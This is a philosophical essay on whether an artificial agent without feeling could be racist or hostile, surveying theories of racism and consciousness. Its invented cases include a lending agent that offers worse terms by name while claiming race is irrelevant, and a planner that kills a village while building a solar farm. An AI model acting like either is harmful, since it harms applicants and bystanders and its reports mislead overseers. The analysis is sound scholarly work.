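# Whether an artificial agent could be racist or hostile to life without sentience or relation to others

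## The question and the concepts it needs

Whether an artificial agent could be racist or hostile to living things is a question for philosophy of mind, ethics and computer science. Racism and hostility are ordinarily attributed to people, who have feelings, understand at least some of what they do, and live among others whom they like, fear or look down on. A machine may lack all of these features. The question is which of them the two attitudes require, and whether an agent that lacks one could still have an attitude that deserves the name.

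People already call machines racist. In 2009 Wanda Zamen, who is white, and Desi Cryer, who is Black, showed in a video that a Hewlett-Packard webcam followed her face and ignored his, and Cryer joked that "Hewlett-Packard computers are racist". In *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) attribute the fault to the webcam's method of finding faces, which probably relied on contrast, such as that between skin and the whites of the eyes, and so worked less well on dark skin. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute, Uber drivers protesting against the company's identity-checking algorithm also called it racist. In *Can a machine be racist?*, Barbour raises the question after telling the story of Robert McDaniel, a Chicago man with only minor, non-violent brushes with the law. In 2013 a group including two police officers and a social worker came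 to his door because a program had rated whoever lived at his address as unusually likely to be involved in a shooting.

An equally ordinary reply is that an algorithm can't be racist because it has no opinions. The subtitle of Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?* begins "No, the machine has no opinion", and the article argues that a system of pure calculation has no thoughts, intentions or choices. The site argues for human exceptionalism, so the article is an example of the view and not evidence for it. A companion piece from Mind Matters (2019) compares software to Superman, who may have been racist but was never a person, and argues that anger at him is really anger at cultural history. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, reports that many AI researchers similarly regard talk of biased algorithms as a category mistake, like calling the number seven cruel.

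### Conduct, attitude and blame

Cryer's joke and the reply to it could both be true. He complained about what the webcam did to Black users, and the reply was that nothing inside a machine thinks ill of anyone. It helps to ask separately whether an agent's conduct is racist or hostile, whether the agent has a racist or hostile attitude, and whether anyone can rightly blame it, because the answers may differ for a single machine.

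Conduct is the easiest of these to observe but not always easy to classify, because the same rule can discriminate in one setting and be harmless in another. Stinson gives the example of alphabetical order, which school boards in the Toronto area used in 2020 to assign pupils to online classes. The boards then fell behind in hiring teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Surname initials can correlate with race. Stinson calculates from the 2000 United States census that 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of those who identified as white. Stinson also recalls supervising an examination in which alphabetical sorting had put some eighty students in one hall, all but one of them Asian, but none of them was disadvantaged by it.

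Sandvig and colleagues add that one can judge an algorithm's conduct by its rules or by its consequences. They imagine a surveillance system that picks people out by the hue and saturation of their skin. Judged by its consequences, the same program might be racist in Singapore but not in Finland, because the daylight differs. A judgement by rules does not depend on such local facts. The United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, forbids the use of race in certain decisions whatever the results. Neither test requires Sandvig and colleagues to know what anyone intended, and they think a search for intent would be fruitless in the webcam case.

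The question of attitude is about why an agent acted as it did. A landlord who turns a family away out of contempt does them the same damage as one who turns them away because a clerk lost their form, but only the first has a negative attitude toward the family.

Several parties may be to blame for a bias, or none. Stinson separates where a bias lies in a system from who is responsible for it, since careful people can gather a skewed data set and well-meaning programmers can build a biased model. The people involved may have been reckless, if they knowingly created an unreasonable risk, or negligent, if they missed a risk they should have noticed. Whether the machine itself could be at fault depends on whether it could be a moral agent. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible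 for its actions.

Those who doubt that machines could have these attitudes usually argue that machines lack feeling, understanding or relation to others. Perhaps nobody can hate or despise without ever having felt anything. Understanding might mean grasping what a race is or what harm is, or it might mean the more demanding grasp that some treatment of people is wrong. Relation to others means belonging to a group, dealing with members of other groups and living under shared norms. These requirements may not be independent. Semler lists philosophers who hold that understanding depends on consciousness, and for them an agent without feeling also lacks understanding. However, their claims concern moral agency, and applying them to prejudice requires a further argument.

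### Consciousness, sentience and the zombie

"Feeling" needs a more precise definition here than it has in everyday speech. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and separated two things that writers had confused. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing, smelling and being in pain. Information is access-conscious when a system can use it for reasoning, memory and action, whether or not the system feels anything.

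Block's illustration starts from blindsight, in which some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal when an experimenter makes them guess. Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge of a line simply pops into his thoughts. He could reason from it, mention it and act on it without any visual experience of the line. No such patient seems to exist, but Block uses the case to show that access without experience is at least coherent.

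Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, and is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. Some authors treat the two terms as synonyms, but Semler notes that the experience of seeing a square need not be pleasant or unpleasant. A being that had only experiences like that would be conscious but not sentient. The difference matters for hostility because hatred requires sentience if it must feel good or bad, but phenomenal consciousness is enough if hatred only needs a subject of experience.

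Philosophers test claims of this sort by imagining a zombie. In the version most relevant to machines, a zombie functions exactly as a human being does but has no experiences. It pulls its hand from a hot stove and screams, but it feels no pain. Block's example is a robot that is computationally identical to a person but whose silicon brain does not support experience. *Zombies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a stricter definition that requires a match in every physical respect. It does so because its main topic is whether zombies refute physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and many physicalists already accept that a merely functional duplicate might lack experience.

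A landlord who despises a minority might have a zombie twin, who turns away the same applicants, tells the same jokes and gives the same excuses to the housing inspector, but has no conscious experience. Whether the twin is as racist as the landlord or only behaves like a racist depends on whether racism requires feeling.

The twin lives among other people, as the landlord does, so he cannot show whether prejudice requires relations with others. Testing that would require an agent that has never met anybody. Some philosophers also deny that the idea of such a twin makes sense. Functionalists hold that mental states consist in causal relations among inputs, internal states and behaviour, and therefore that a being with all the human functions would have human experiences too. Daniel Dennett argued that people who claim to imagine a zombie have underestimated the task and imagined something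 else. If he is right, the twin feels what the landlord feels, and the case cannot separate function from feeling.

Researchers also disagree about which existing machines, if any, are conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combined evidence about current language models with different weightings of the main theories of consciousness. The resulting probabilities ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that this spread shows how much the results depend on the assumptions and is not an empirical range. They also think that AI systems may already have some degree of access consciousness, since these systems can report on some of their internal states and seem to have some control over them. Given this disagreement, it makes sense to make the question conditional and ask what follows about an agent's attitudes if it feels nothing.

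### Attitude, disposition, prejudice and bias

An attitude is a state directed at something, such as believing a claim, wanting an outcome, hating a person or disregarding someone's interests. A disposition is a tendency to act, reason or react in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass has a disposition to break when it falls, but it has no attitudes. Philosophers disagree about whether an attitude is anything more than a rich enough set of dispositions. Block's definition of access consciousness requires that information be "poised" for use, and Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes this to mean that the system is disposed to use the information in a certain way.

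Prejudice is an unjustified negative stance towards people because of the group others place them in. Theories of racism disagree about whether this stance is a false belief, a feeling, a wish or a failure of regard. The disagreement matters to whether a machine could be racist, because a failure of regard looks easier to attribute to a machine than a feeling does.

Bias is the broader term. It means a systematic tilt in judgement or treatment, whether or not it comes from an attitude. Stinson draws on a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum that separates neutral, statistical senses of the word from bias of moral import, meaning unfair discrimination. On their account, a system discriminates unfairly when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A machine can do this without having any view of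 the people it disadvantages. Psychologists also speak of implicit bias in humans, a tendency to judge or treat groups unequally that the person does not endorse and may not notice.

### Language models and agents

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks that developers train to continue text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the network over text that often contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its numerical parameters so that it gives each token a higher probability based on the ones before it. In fine-tuning, they continue training on smaller sets of examples, such as instructions with good answers. In preference tuning, they commonly use human judgements of answers to train a second model that scores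 them, and then adjust the language model towards higher scores. One aim of this last stage is to prevent hate speech.

A language model becomes an agent when developers wrap it in code that lets it act, for example by approving a loan rather than only writing about one. Van Duijn and colleagues call this code a harness. It builds the prompts, calls outside tools such as a browser or a database, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is complete.

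### Three invented agents

Real systems are messy, and it is useful to have some simple cases in which the facts are not in dispute.

The screening formula ranks people who want to rent a flat by adding up points for income, past arrears and postcode. It has no representation of a person or a race, and race is not among its inputs. But people of different races live in different postcodes, so the formula rejects more applicants of one race than of others with the same income and payment record. The engineer Yonatan Zunger, whom Mind Matters quotes, made the same point about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and does not take race as an input. He said that housing in Broward County, Florida, is so segregated that an address is as good a guide to race as a direct statement.

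The lending agent is a language model in a harness that reads loan applications, corresponds with applicants and sets their interest rates. When asked, it replies that race is irrelevant to credit. But when two applications match except for the name, it offers worse terms to the applicant whose name suggests one particular race. No one instructed it to do this, and its written explanations never mention race. In a human loan officer, this would look like implicit bias or possibly lying. It is harder to know how much weight to give the lending agent's statements. Chandaria and colleagues point out, in discussing signs of consciousness, that a system built to reproduce human conversation will produce human-sounding reports whether or not it has the states those reports normally signal. The same worry applies to the agent's claim that race is irrelevant to credit.

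An artificial planner has to build a solar farm at the lowest cost. Its goal specifies a number of panels and a budget, and includes nothing about who or what lives on the land. The cheapest site has a village and many animals on it, and the planner clears the ground with them still there, killing them. It does not single out any race, and the deaths do not help it reach its goal, since an empty field would have served as well. Hostility, in the strict sense, treats harm to others as a reason for an act, while indifference gives that harm no weight for or against. This distinction helps determine which attitude, if any, the planner has.

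### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Conceptual arguments can show what our terms imply. The example of the landlord's twin can show whether a definition of racism includes feeling, but not whether any actual machine fits that definition. In simulations, researchers can build very simple agents that can't plausibly be said to feel anything, and see under what conditions one group comes to treat another worse. A positive result shows that those conditions are enough to produce this pattern of conduct, though the pattern may or may not amount to prejudice.

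In a controlled experiment, researchers can give a language model the same loan file thousands of times and change only the applicant's name, which no one can do as cleanly with a human loan officer. The results are good evidence of the model's dispositions, at least under the test conditions. Observing systems in use shows actual harm to real people, but that harm can have many possible causes at once, such as the data, the design and the staff who act on the output.

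Studies of how people judge machines are evidence about the people judging. They can establish whether ordinary speakers call a program that discriminates prejudiced, and whether they blame it less than a person who did the same. Such findings matter if ordinary usage helps to determine what "racist" means. But they need careful handling because, as Chandaria and colleagues observe, people readily see minds wherever they see purposeful behaviour.

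## What racism is, and whether each account admits an agent that feels nothing

Philosophers who define racism mostly agree that it concerns race and deserves criticism, but they disagree about why it deserves criticism. *Racist perception* (Scott, 2026) sorts their theories by the reason they give. In moral accounts, the reason is bad character or bad attitudes, such as contempt. In epistemic accounts, it is a distortion of the truth, for example by beliefs that survive any evidence against them. In socio-political accounts, it is a connection with unjust social arrangements such as white supremacy. Most of these philosophers were writing about people and institutions, so applying their definitions to a machine takes some inference.

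### Ill will and disregard

J. L. A. Garcia gave the best-known moral account of racism in his 1996 essay *The Heart of Racism*. According to *Racism in the Heart* (2014), MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the essay, Garcia held that a definition must fit the way people now use the word and explain what is morally wrong with racism. He defined racism as a vicious lack of concern or respect for people because of their supposed race. He calls the account volitional because it places racism in what people want and care about, not in what they believe or do. A person who never acts on racial ill will is therefore still a racist, while a person who makes prejudiced judgements about a race need not be one.

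Garcia (2018), in *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis*, lists five attitudes that would each make someone an anti-Black racist. Such a person might want Black people to fare badly, be completely indifferent to how they fare, or have only a slight desire for them to fare well. The person might also have a concern for them that never leads to action, or one so condescending that it amounts to disrespect.

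This definition easily covers slavery, lynching and the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. Garcia also thinks it works better than definitions based on effects when an act has unintended consequences. He imagines an act of racist violence that provokes such a backlash that, in the long run, it weakens racial disadvantage more than it supports it. The act is surely still racist because of its motive.

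On this view, an institution can also be racist when somebody's racism "infects" it, which can happen when people design it, set it up, carry out its policies or merely leave it as it is. Garcia discusses an example from the legal scholar Charles Lawrence, who asked whether a rise in subway fares could be institutional racism because Black residents depend more on public transport. Garcia answers that the unequal effect does not make the rise racist. But if officials know about the effect and do nothing because they don't care about Black people's welfare, it is racist of them to keep the higher fare. In a 1996 passage quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare, he adds that institutional racism can outlast the racists, because officials may go on applying a policy that someone designed to disadvantage a racial group, without understanding its purpose.

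Suppose two landlords use the same screening formula. The first included postcodes to keep out a minority, and the second copied the formula from a textbook and never thought about race. Both landlords reject the same families, but on Garcia's account only the first landlord's formula is racist, and only derivatively, because the landlord's racism infects it. If the second landlord learned of the effect and kept the formula because he did not care what happened to families of that race, his use of it would become racist too. The formula has no attitude in either case. Garcia holds that rules and systems cannot themselves discriminate, because only a "personal agent", meaning a human being or a group of people acting together, takes factors into account and chooses on that basis. He discusses racist objects in *A Volitional Account of Racist Beliefs, Contamination, and Objects* (2018), and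 these are probably the closest thing in his theory to a racist formula.

Mills (2003), in *"Heart" Attack*, objects to Garcia's account on the grounds that ill will is not necessary for racism, that the account tacitly relies on racist beliefs, and that it changes the everyday meaning of the word while claiming to capture it. Mills also objects to making racism wrong by definition, and prefers structural analyses from the political left. Tommie Shelby's *Is Racism in the Heart?* (2002) concludes that racism requires racist beliefs and that ill will is not enough. One of its challenges, as listed by MIT OpenCourseWare, is to explain what it is to hate someone just because they are Black. The hater must presumably have some idea of what being Black amounts to.

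Garcia can answer some of these objections. Several of his five attitudes involve no wish to harm anyone, so he can agree that racism does not need ill will in the narrow sense. On belief, he replied in 1996 that people with racist beliefs probably have racist desires too, whichever came first. He returned to Shelby's objections in *Virtue Ethics in Social Theory* (2023), where, according to Sundstrom's *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2023), he defends his account against three charges: that it borrows the wrongness of racism from ordinary usage instead of explaining it, that it wrongly separates intention from belief, and that it cannot fully account for some troubling mental states that did not originate in ill will. In the abstract on PhilArchive, he claims to counter only some of Shelby's contentions. The charge about belief seems at least partly right, since an agent cannot disregard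 people because of their race unless it represents them, in some way, as having one, and this requirement is enough to rule out the screening formula.

The lending agent is a harder case. Garcia's list doesn't mention experience, and caring too little about people seems to be a matter of how much weight their interests get in a decision. If the agent pursues only the bank's profit, it is equally indifferent to all applicants, so its indifference isn't racial. It would come closer to Garcia's definition if it normally looked after applicants' interests, for example by warning them about fees, but did so less for one race.

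Race would also have to be among the lending agent's reasons. Garcia points out that dragging a match along an emery strip lights it but is not the match's reason for lighting. Similarly, when an experimenter changes the name on an application and the interest rate rises, the result shows that the name is a cause, but not that race is one of the agent's reasons. The philosopher Amelia Wirts has argued that American law should require only a causal link of this kind to establish discriminatory intent. Garcia replies that a court which infers intent from a causal link is still inferring a state of mind, just as someone who sees an executioner lead a prisoner away and infers a beheading is still inferring the condition of the prisoner's body. He does allow that an agent may discriminate without being aware of it, so the lending agent could be discriminating even if its explanations never mention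 race.

Much then depends on how the agent gets from the name to the rate. In *Racism, Psychology, and Morality* (2010), Garcia argues that a mere tendency to associate Black people with negative concepts falls short of prejudice and need not be morally objectionable. He would have to say the same of an agent whose offers come only from associations between words in its training text.

### Antipathy and inferiority

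Lawrence Blum, in *I'm Not a Racist, But...* (2002), divides racism into antipathy towards a racial group and treating the group as inferior. Either can occur without the other. A slaveholder may be fond of people he considers beneath him, and someone may hate a minority he thinks cleverer than his own group. Blum reserves the word "racism" for serious wrongs, partly because calling every racial mishap racist obscures how they differ. An ignorant remark, for example, may be bad without expressing hatred or contempt.

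Of the attitudes that philosophers have identified with racism, antipathy is the hardest to attribute to an agent that feels nothing, because dislike is ordinarily unpleasant, though whether it has to be is a question about emotions in general. Treating people as inferior looks easier to attribute. If the lending agent asks applicants of one race for extra documents and takes everyone else at their word, it treats the first group as less trustworthy. However, a higher interest rate may reflect only an estimate of risk, and an agent can think that somebody is likely to miss a payment without thinking that they matter less. Blum's description would fit only if something in the agent ranked people's standing as well as their odds of repaying.

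### Attitudes that distort the truth

Research suggests that people, including police officers, tend to misperceive Black suspects as holding weapons. Scott uses this to argue that Garcia and Blum define racism too narrowly. When someone regularly mistakes phones for guns in Black people's hands, most of us take it as good evidence of racism. But many states of mind could cause the error, including false beliefs, fears and habits of attention, and only a few of them amount to ill will or contempt. Scott argues that if racism consisted only of those few, the error would be weak evidence of it and our ordinary reaction would be irrational. He makes the same objection to Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that personal racism requires beliefs that resist evidence, since people would drop many false beliefs about race if someone corrected them.

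This argument assumes that ill will and contempt cause only a small share of actual misperceptions, but the number of other possible causes does not establish that. In a society full of racial hatred, a tendency to mistakenly see guns might be strong evidence of hatred. Scott also allows that people may be wrong to call perceptions racist at all, and he draws his conclusion on the assumption that they are right.

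*Putting Racism Back in the Head* (2025) defines a racist attitude as a partly cognitive attitude about racial groups that distorts the truth when its holder forms other attitudes representing those groups. For example, an officer's belief that Black men are violent is racist if it leads the officer to judge that a particular man is armed. How racist a person is depends on how many such attitudes the person has and how significant they are. It does not matter whether the attitudes are immoral or irrational, how the person acquired them, or which race they concern.

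Scott distinguishes attitudes that make someone racist from perceptions that merely manifest racism. Whether a perception is racist depends on how it came about. He imagines a policeman who hallucinates a banana one day, a teacup the next and a gun on the third, when he happens to be looking at a Black man. Another policeman, after a traumatic shooting, sees guns in everyone's hands. Neither has a racist perception, although a racist officer may see the same thing. A racist officer who hallucinates a gun may also happen to be right, if the suspect has one that the officer did not see properly, and the perception would still be racist.

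The most serious difficulty for Scott's account is that distortion is so common. He says that a racial attitude can distort merely by being false, so a schoolchild who misreads a table and comes to believe that people in one racial group are mostly left-handed would have a racist attitude. Scott can reply that racism comes in degrees and that this attitude is too insignificant to make the child a racist, though he leaves open where the threshold lies. But the theory then depends heavily on significance, and it is hard to see what could make one distortion more significant than another except the harm or disrespect involved. Appealing to those would bring back the moral considerations he wants to do without.

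Of the accounts that require an attitude, this one admits machines most easily. It requires no ill will or moral failing, and nothing in its definition requires experience. It still excludes the screening formula, which has no attitude about racial groups. It probably also excludes the webcam that failed to follow Desi Cryer's face, because Scott says that a relative tendency to miss dark-skinned people in dark places should not count as a sign of racism on any view. The lending agent is a good candidate, because if it has something like the belief that people of a certain race are unreliable, and this skews its estimates for individual applicants, the belief meets the definition.

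Suppose that, because of poverty, applicants of one race default more often than others whose files look the same. An agent that charged them more might be unfair without distorting anything, and Scott's definition would not apply to it. An agent's bias may also not come from a state about race at all. Philosophers have described human biases that seem to be like this, such as when a person's perceptual system becomes better tuned to the faces they see most often. Scott thinks one could reasonably count these as racist attitudes or decline to, and the same uncertainty would extend to a network whose training had merely tuned it to some names better than others.

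### What a mind makes salient

Jessie Munton locates prejudice partly in salience, meaning which information comes readily to attention. On this view, a person with no false beliefs about a group could still be prejudiced if its crimes always came to mind first and its achievements had to be looked for. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* illustrates a related effect with a study in which Princeton and Dartmouth supporters watched a film of the same American football game between the two universities. The Princeton supporters reported nearly twice as many rule violations by Dartmouth as the Dartmouth supporters did. Scott also mentions patterns of salience among the mental states that could distort perception, and cites Munton on how unjust surroundings can give people biased expectations about race.

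A search engine is a natural test because its job is to rank information. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, cite the information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble's finding that Google returned pornography for "Black girls" and innocuous images for "white girls". According to Noble, people post images in ways that link Black people with pornography and criminality, and the algorithm predicts that this is what users are looking for. Each result might be accurate, in that the page exists and contains the search terms, so the fault would lie in the ranking.

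The fit is only partial, because a prejudiced person's patterns of salience shape that person's own reasoning, whereas the engine's ranking shapes what its users notice. Arguably, the engine contributes to prejudice in other people without being prejudiced itself. This changes if the system acts on its own ranking. If a language model searches for information about a loan applicant, reads only the top results and then decides whether to lend, what comes first skews its own decision. The agent could be prejudiced in this way if a certain kind of name made it give more weight to a missed payment than to five years of regular payments in the same file.

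Salience can be legitimate. A doctor checking for sickle-cell disease has good reason to think of a patient's ancestry early on, and a historian of lynching will constantly have racial violence in mind. The account therefore needs a standard for when information about a group is unduly prominent, and the standard will vary with the task. The account doesn't require feeling, because an agent can be prejudiced in this sense if it has information about a group and some of that information is too readily available for use. Availability for use is close to what Block meant by access consciousness.

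### Racism as ideology

In Shelby's own account, racism is an ideology that legitimises the subordination and exploitation of a race. By an ideology he means a widely held, loosely connected set of beliefs and implicit judgements that misrepresent important facts about society and thereby help to create or maintain unjust relations between people. Individuals are racist when they think in line with this racial ideology. This explains how someone who hates nobody can take part in racial oppression. For example, a kindly official who believes that a minority is happiest in menial work may do more to keep its members there than a man who shouts insults.

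Scott raises two objections. The first is that if a perception were racist just because it fitted or reinforced an ideology, the officer with random hallucinations and the officer with racist beliefs would have equally racist perceptions. Shelby can avoid this result because he locates racism in beliefs and judgements that people actually hold. The second objection, which is harder for him to avoid, is that hatred of a dominant group by members of a subordinate one may not count as racism, because it does nothing to support the prevailing ideology. Some people, who define racism as prejudice plus power, welcome this consequence, and Scott concedes that he cannot settle the dispute with them in passing.

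A language model learns from text people wrote, and if a racist ideology is widespread, some of that text will express it. The lending agent could pass the ideology on in letters that assume certain applicants are careless with money. That would be a racist effect, but a book can have the same effect without believing its contents. To attribute a racist attitude to the agent on Shelby's account, one would have to show that the assumption guides its decisions as a belief would. The screening formula contains no beliefs about anyone, but it could still support a racist ideology if people saw which families it rejected and concluded that those families must be bad tenants.

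### Practices and structures

Sally Haslanger places racism in social practices and structures as well as in attitudes. She wants partly to explain how members of a racial group can be worse off because of their race even when nobody intends it. According to Garcia, she suggests that the link between group membership and the harm may be a "nonaccidental correlation". A policy that hurts the group only by chance is not enough, since almost any policy does that to some group.

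Garcia objects that this brings the agent's mind back in. The accidental result of an action, he says, is one that the agent neither intends nor foresees, so a correlation that is not accidental must be one that somebody intended or foresaw. He sets out the reasoning in symbols in a footnote. It begins with the premise that if an outcome is accidental, nobody intended it and nobody foresaw it:

A → (not I and not F)

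By contraposition, if somebody intended or foresaw the outcome, it was not accidental:

(I or F) → not A

This step is valid, but the objection depends on the converse, that if an outcome was not accidental, then somebody intended or foresaw it. The premise does not entail that. Garcia could derive it by defining "accidental" as "neither intended nor foreseen", but Haslanger has no reason to accept that definition. The height of the tide correlates non-accidentally with the position of the moon, and did so long before anybody existed to foresee it.

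In *What Does It Mean to Say "The Criminal Justice System Is Racist"?* (2023), Wirts defends another structural account. As Sundstrom reports her view, a system is racist when its patterns operate "as if it were designed to disproportionately harm" a racial group, and particularly so when the patterns feed racist symbols such as the idea of the Black criminal. Wirts says she is trying to explain why the criminal justice system produces the disparities it does, not to capture "common-sense race talk". Her account therefore doesn't have to match how ordinary speakers use the word, but it also may not contradict someone who says, in the ordinary sense, that a machine can't be racist. The philosopher Michael Hardimon, whose contribution Sundstrom also introduces, argues that racism is not essentially systemic. Structures may come to run independently of anyone's intentions, but people design,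 start and often operate them.

The screening formula fits the structural accounts better than any account of attitudes. In a city with segregated housing, it keeps the same families out year after year, much as a deliberate policy of exclusion would. A structural theorist can call that racist without finding anything racist in the formula or its users. Strictly, "racist" describes the practice of screening tenants this way in that city. If a landlord used the formula in a town where postcodes had no connection with race, the practice would not be racist. Similarly, Sandvig and colleagues thought a surveillance program might be racist in Singapore but not in Finland.

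### Discrimination without intent

Some philosophers set aside the definition of racism and ask what makes it wrong to treat people differently by race. American law addresses a version of this question. Kassam and Marino describe its distinction between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice has worse results for a protected group. An employer may defend a disparate impact by showing that the business needs the practice. For example, a strength test may be lawful for firefighters but not for teachers. Under a numerical standard, one group's selection rate should also not fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.7, which is below the four-fifths standard.

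Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which means treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether it does so depends on what the treatment means in a particular society, given its history and who has power over whom, rather than on anyone's intention. Seating bus passengers by race in Alabama in 1955 demeaned Black passengers whatever the driver thought about it, whereas seating them by surname usually would not.

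T. M. Scanlon has a related view. When a racial group is so widely believed to be inferior that its members lose access to important goods, he thinks further decisions that deny them such goods without sufficient justification are wrong, even if the person deciding is merely lazy. Garcia accepts that nobody should have to live in a society that marks them out as inferior, but he asks why a lazy decision should count as racial discrimination when nothing racist went into it. Even if we don't call the decision racial discrimination, it would still be wrong, and a machine could make it.

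It is less clear that a machine's decision can have the meaning that Hellman's account requires. A sign reading "whites only" demeans people although it has no thoughts, so lacking a mind does not in itself rule out demeaning people. But people put up the sign, and passers-by understand it. If applicants never learn that their postcodes counted against them, it is hard to say what the rejection means to anyone. The lending agent's offers would be more clearly demeaning if customers compared them and found that people with names like theirs always paid more.

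Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, propose that all wrongful discrimination shares the fault of being biased. This fault is more general than a moral wrong such as harm or disrespect, which they do not assume all cases share. On the face of it, a machine can be biased without feeling or intending anything.

Of these philosophers, only Kassam and Marino begin from algorithms. Their main concern is proxy discrimination, in which seemingly neutral features stand in for race, as postcodes do in the screening formula. Developers train a program on past cases to predict a measurable outcome, such as how long an employee will stay, and the program finds whatever features correlate with it. Suppose people who live further from an office perform slightly worse there and are also more likely to belong to a particular ethnic group. A hiring program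 that uses distance will then disadvantage that group, even without any information about ethnicity. Kassam and Marino observe that discrimination by proxy was often deliberate before algorithms. In redlining, organisations with racist intentions drew neighbourhood boundaries to influence who could get a mortgage.

A common response to proxy discrimination by algorithms is to aim for parity, for instance by making a program's errors equally frequent in each group. Kassam and Marino argue that if racism is structural, parity is the wrong standard, and each use of an algorithm should instead be judged by whether it deepens or reduces existing racial stratification. For example, the insurance industry calls a premium fair if it matches the expected cost of a person's claims. If racism makes Black people's health worse and their treatment more expensive, insurers that set accurate premiums will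 charge them more, which increases inequality even if every prediction is correct.

Because this standard applies to uses, the same formula can pass in one use and fail in another. A landlord who rejects the families the screening formula ranks lowest adds to segregation, but a city that used the same ranking to offer those families help with their deposits might reduce it.

Garcia's point about luck is a problem here. If an anti-racist programme provoked so much opposition that it left its intended beneficiaries worse off, it would be odd to call the programme racist for that reason. Kassam and Marino could answer that they are evaluating what an algorithm does to people, and that a hospital would withdraw a drug that harmed patients without accusing its inventor of malice. That seems a fair answer if we are deciding whether to keep using the algorithm, but it does not help us decide whether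 the algorithm, or anyone else, has a racist attitude.

### Verdicts on the formula and the lending agent

None of these definitions mentions experience. Feeling matters only if some further claim is true, such as that antipathy has to be unpleasant or that only something able to suffer can care about people. The table applies each account to the screening formula and the lending agent, and counts effects as part of conduct.

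| Account | Screening formula | Lending agent | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia: ill will or disregard | Neither in itself; racist conduct by its users if their racial disregard led them to build or keep it | Racist attitude possible | Whether the agent can care about applicants, and cares less about some because of race |
| Blum: antipathy or treating as inferior | Neither | Racist attitude possible | Whether dislike needs feeling, and whether the agent ranks people's worth or only their risk |
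| Scott: distorting attitudes | Neither | Racist attitude likely | Whether a state about racial groups distorts the agent's estimates |
| Munton: undue salience | Neither | Racist attitude possible | Whether certain names make damaging information too prominent in the agent's own decisions |
| Shelby: ideology | Racist effect possible | Racist effect likely; racist attitude possible | Whether the results support a racist ideology, and whether the agent has beliefs that belong to it |
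| Haslanger: practices and structures | Racist effect | Racist effect | Whether race and unjust disadvantage have a stable, non-accidental link |
| Hellman: demeaning treatment | Racist conduct possible | Racist conduct likely | Whether the treatment marks people as having lower worth in that society |
| Kassam and Marino: social impact | Racist effect | Racist effect | Whether this use of the system deepens racial stratification |

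## Whether an agent can have attitudes without feeling

Definitions of racism that don't mention experience may still require it, because the attitudes they name may require it. If belief requires consciousness, an unconscious lending agent has no belief about race that could distort its estimates. It also has no antipathy if disliking something requires feeling dislike. Whether such an agent could be racist under these definitions therefore depends on what beliefs, desires and hatreds are.

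### Four views of attitudes

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right causal role in a mind. A common metaphor is the "Belief Box". A landlord believes that tenants from a minority damage their flats if his Belief Box contains a representation of this that he can reason from and act on. If he wants the minority out of his building, his "Desire Box" contains a representation of that outcome. Hating the minority would presumably mean having a state that represents its members and regularly produces wishes that they come to harm.

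Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Evidence or testimony typically produces a belief, further evidence can remove it, and the belief combines with desires to produce action. Hatred typically follows a perceived injury or threat, and leads to suspicion, plans to do harm and pleasure in the hated person's misfortune. Pleasure is a feeling, so a functionalist who wants to allow that an unfeeling agent can hate must either leave pleasure out of the definition or define it by its causes and effects too.

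For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). The landlord hates the minority if we can make sense of his conduct only by supposing that he wants its members to suffer. The contents of his head are not directly relevant. Schwitzgebel gives an extreme example in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*: on such a view, a being made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted outwardly like a person who believes it.

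Schwitzgebel's own view is similar but includes feelings. He argues in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) that having an attitude is mainly a matter of matching, well enough, the pattern of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of it. Some of these dispositions are behavioural, such as the landlord's tendency to turn certain applicants away. Others are phenomenal, meaning tendencies to have certain experiences, such as unease when a family from the minority moves in next door. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter further mental states, such as concluding that this family must have caused a stain on the stairs. The dispositions hold only when other things are equal, so the landlord keeps his attitude while he is polite in front of a housing inspector. Schwitzgebel's examples include racist attitudes, and he compares attitudes to personality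 traits, which people also have to different degrees.

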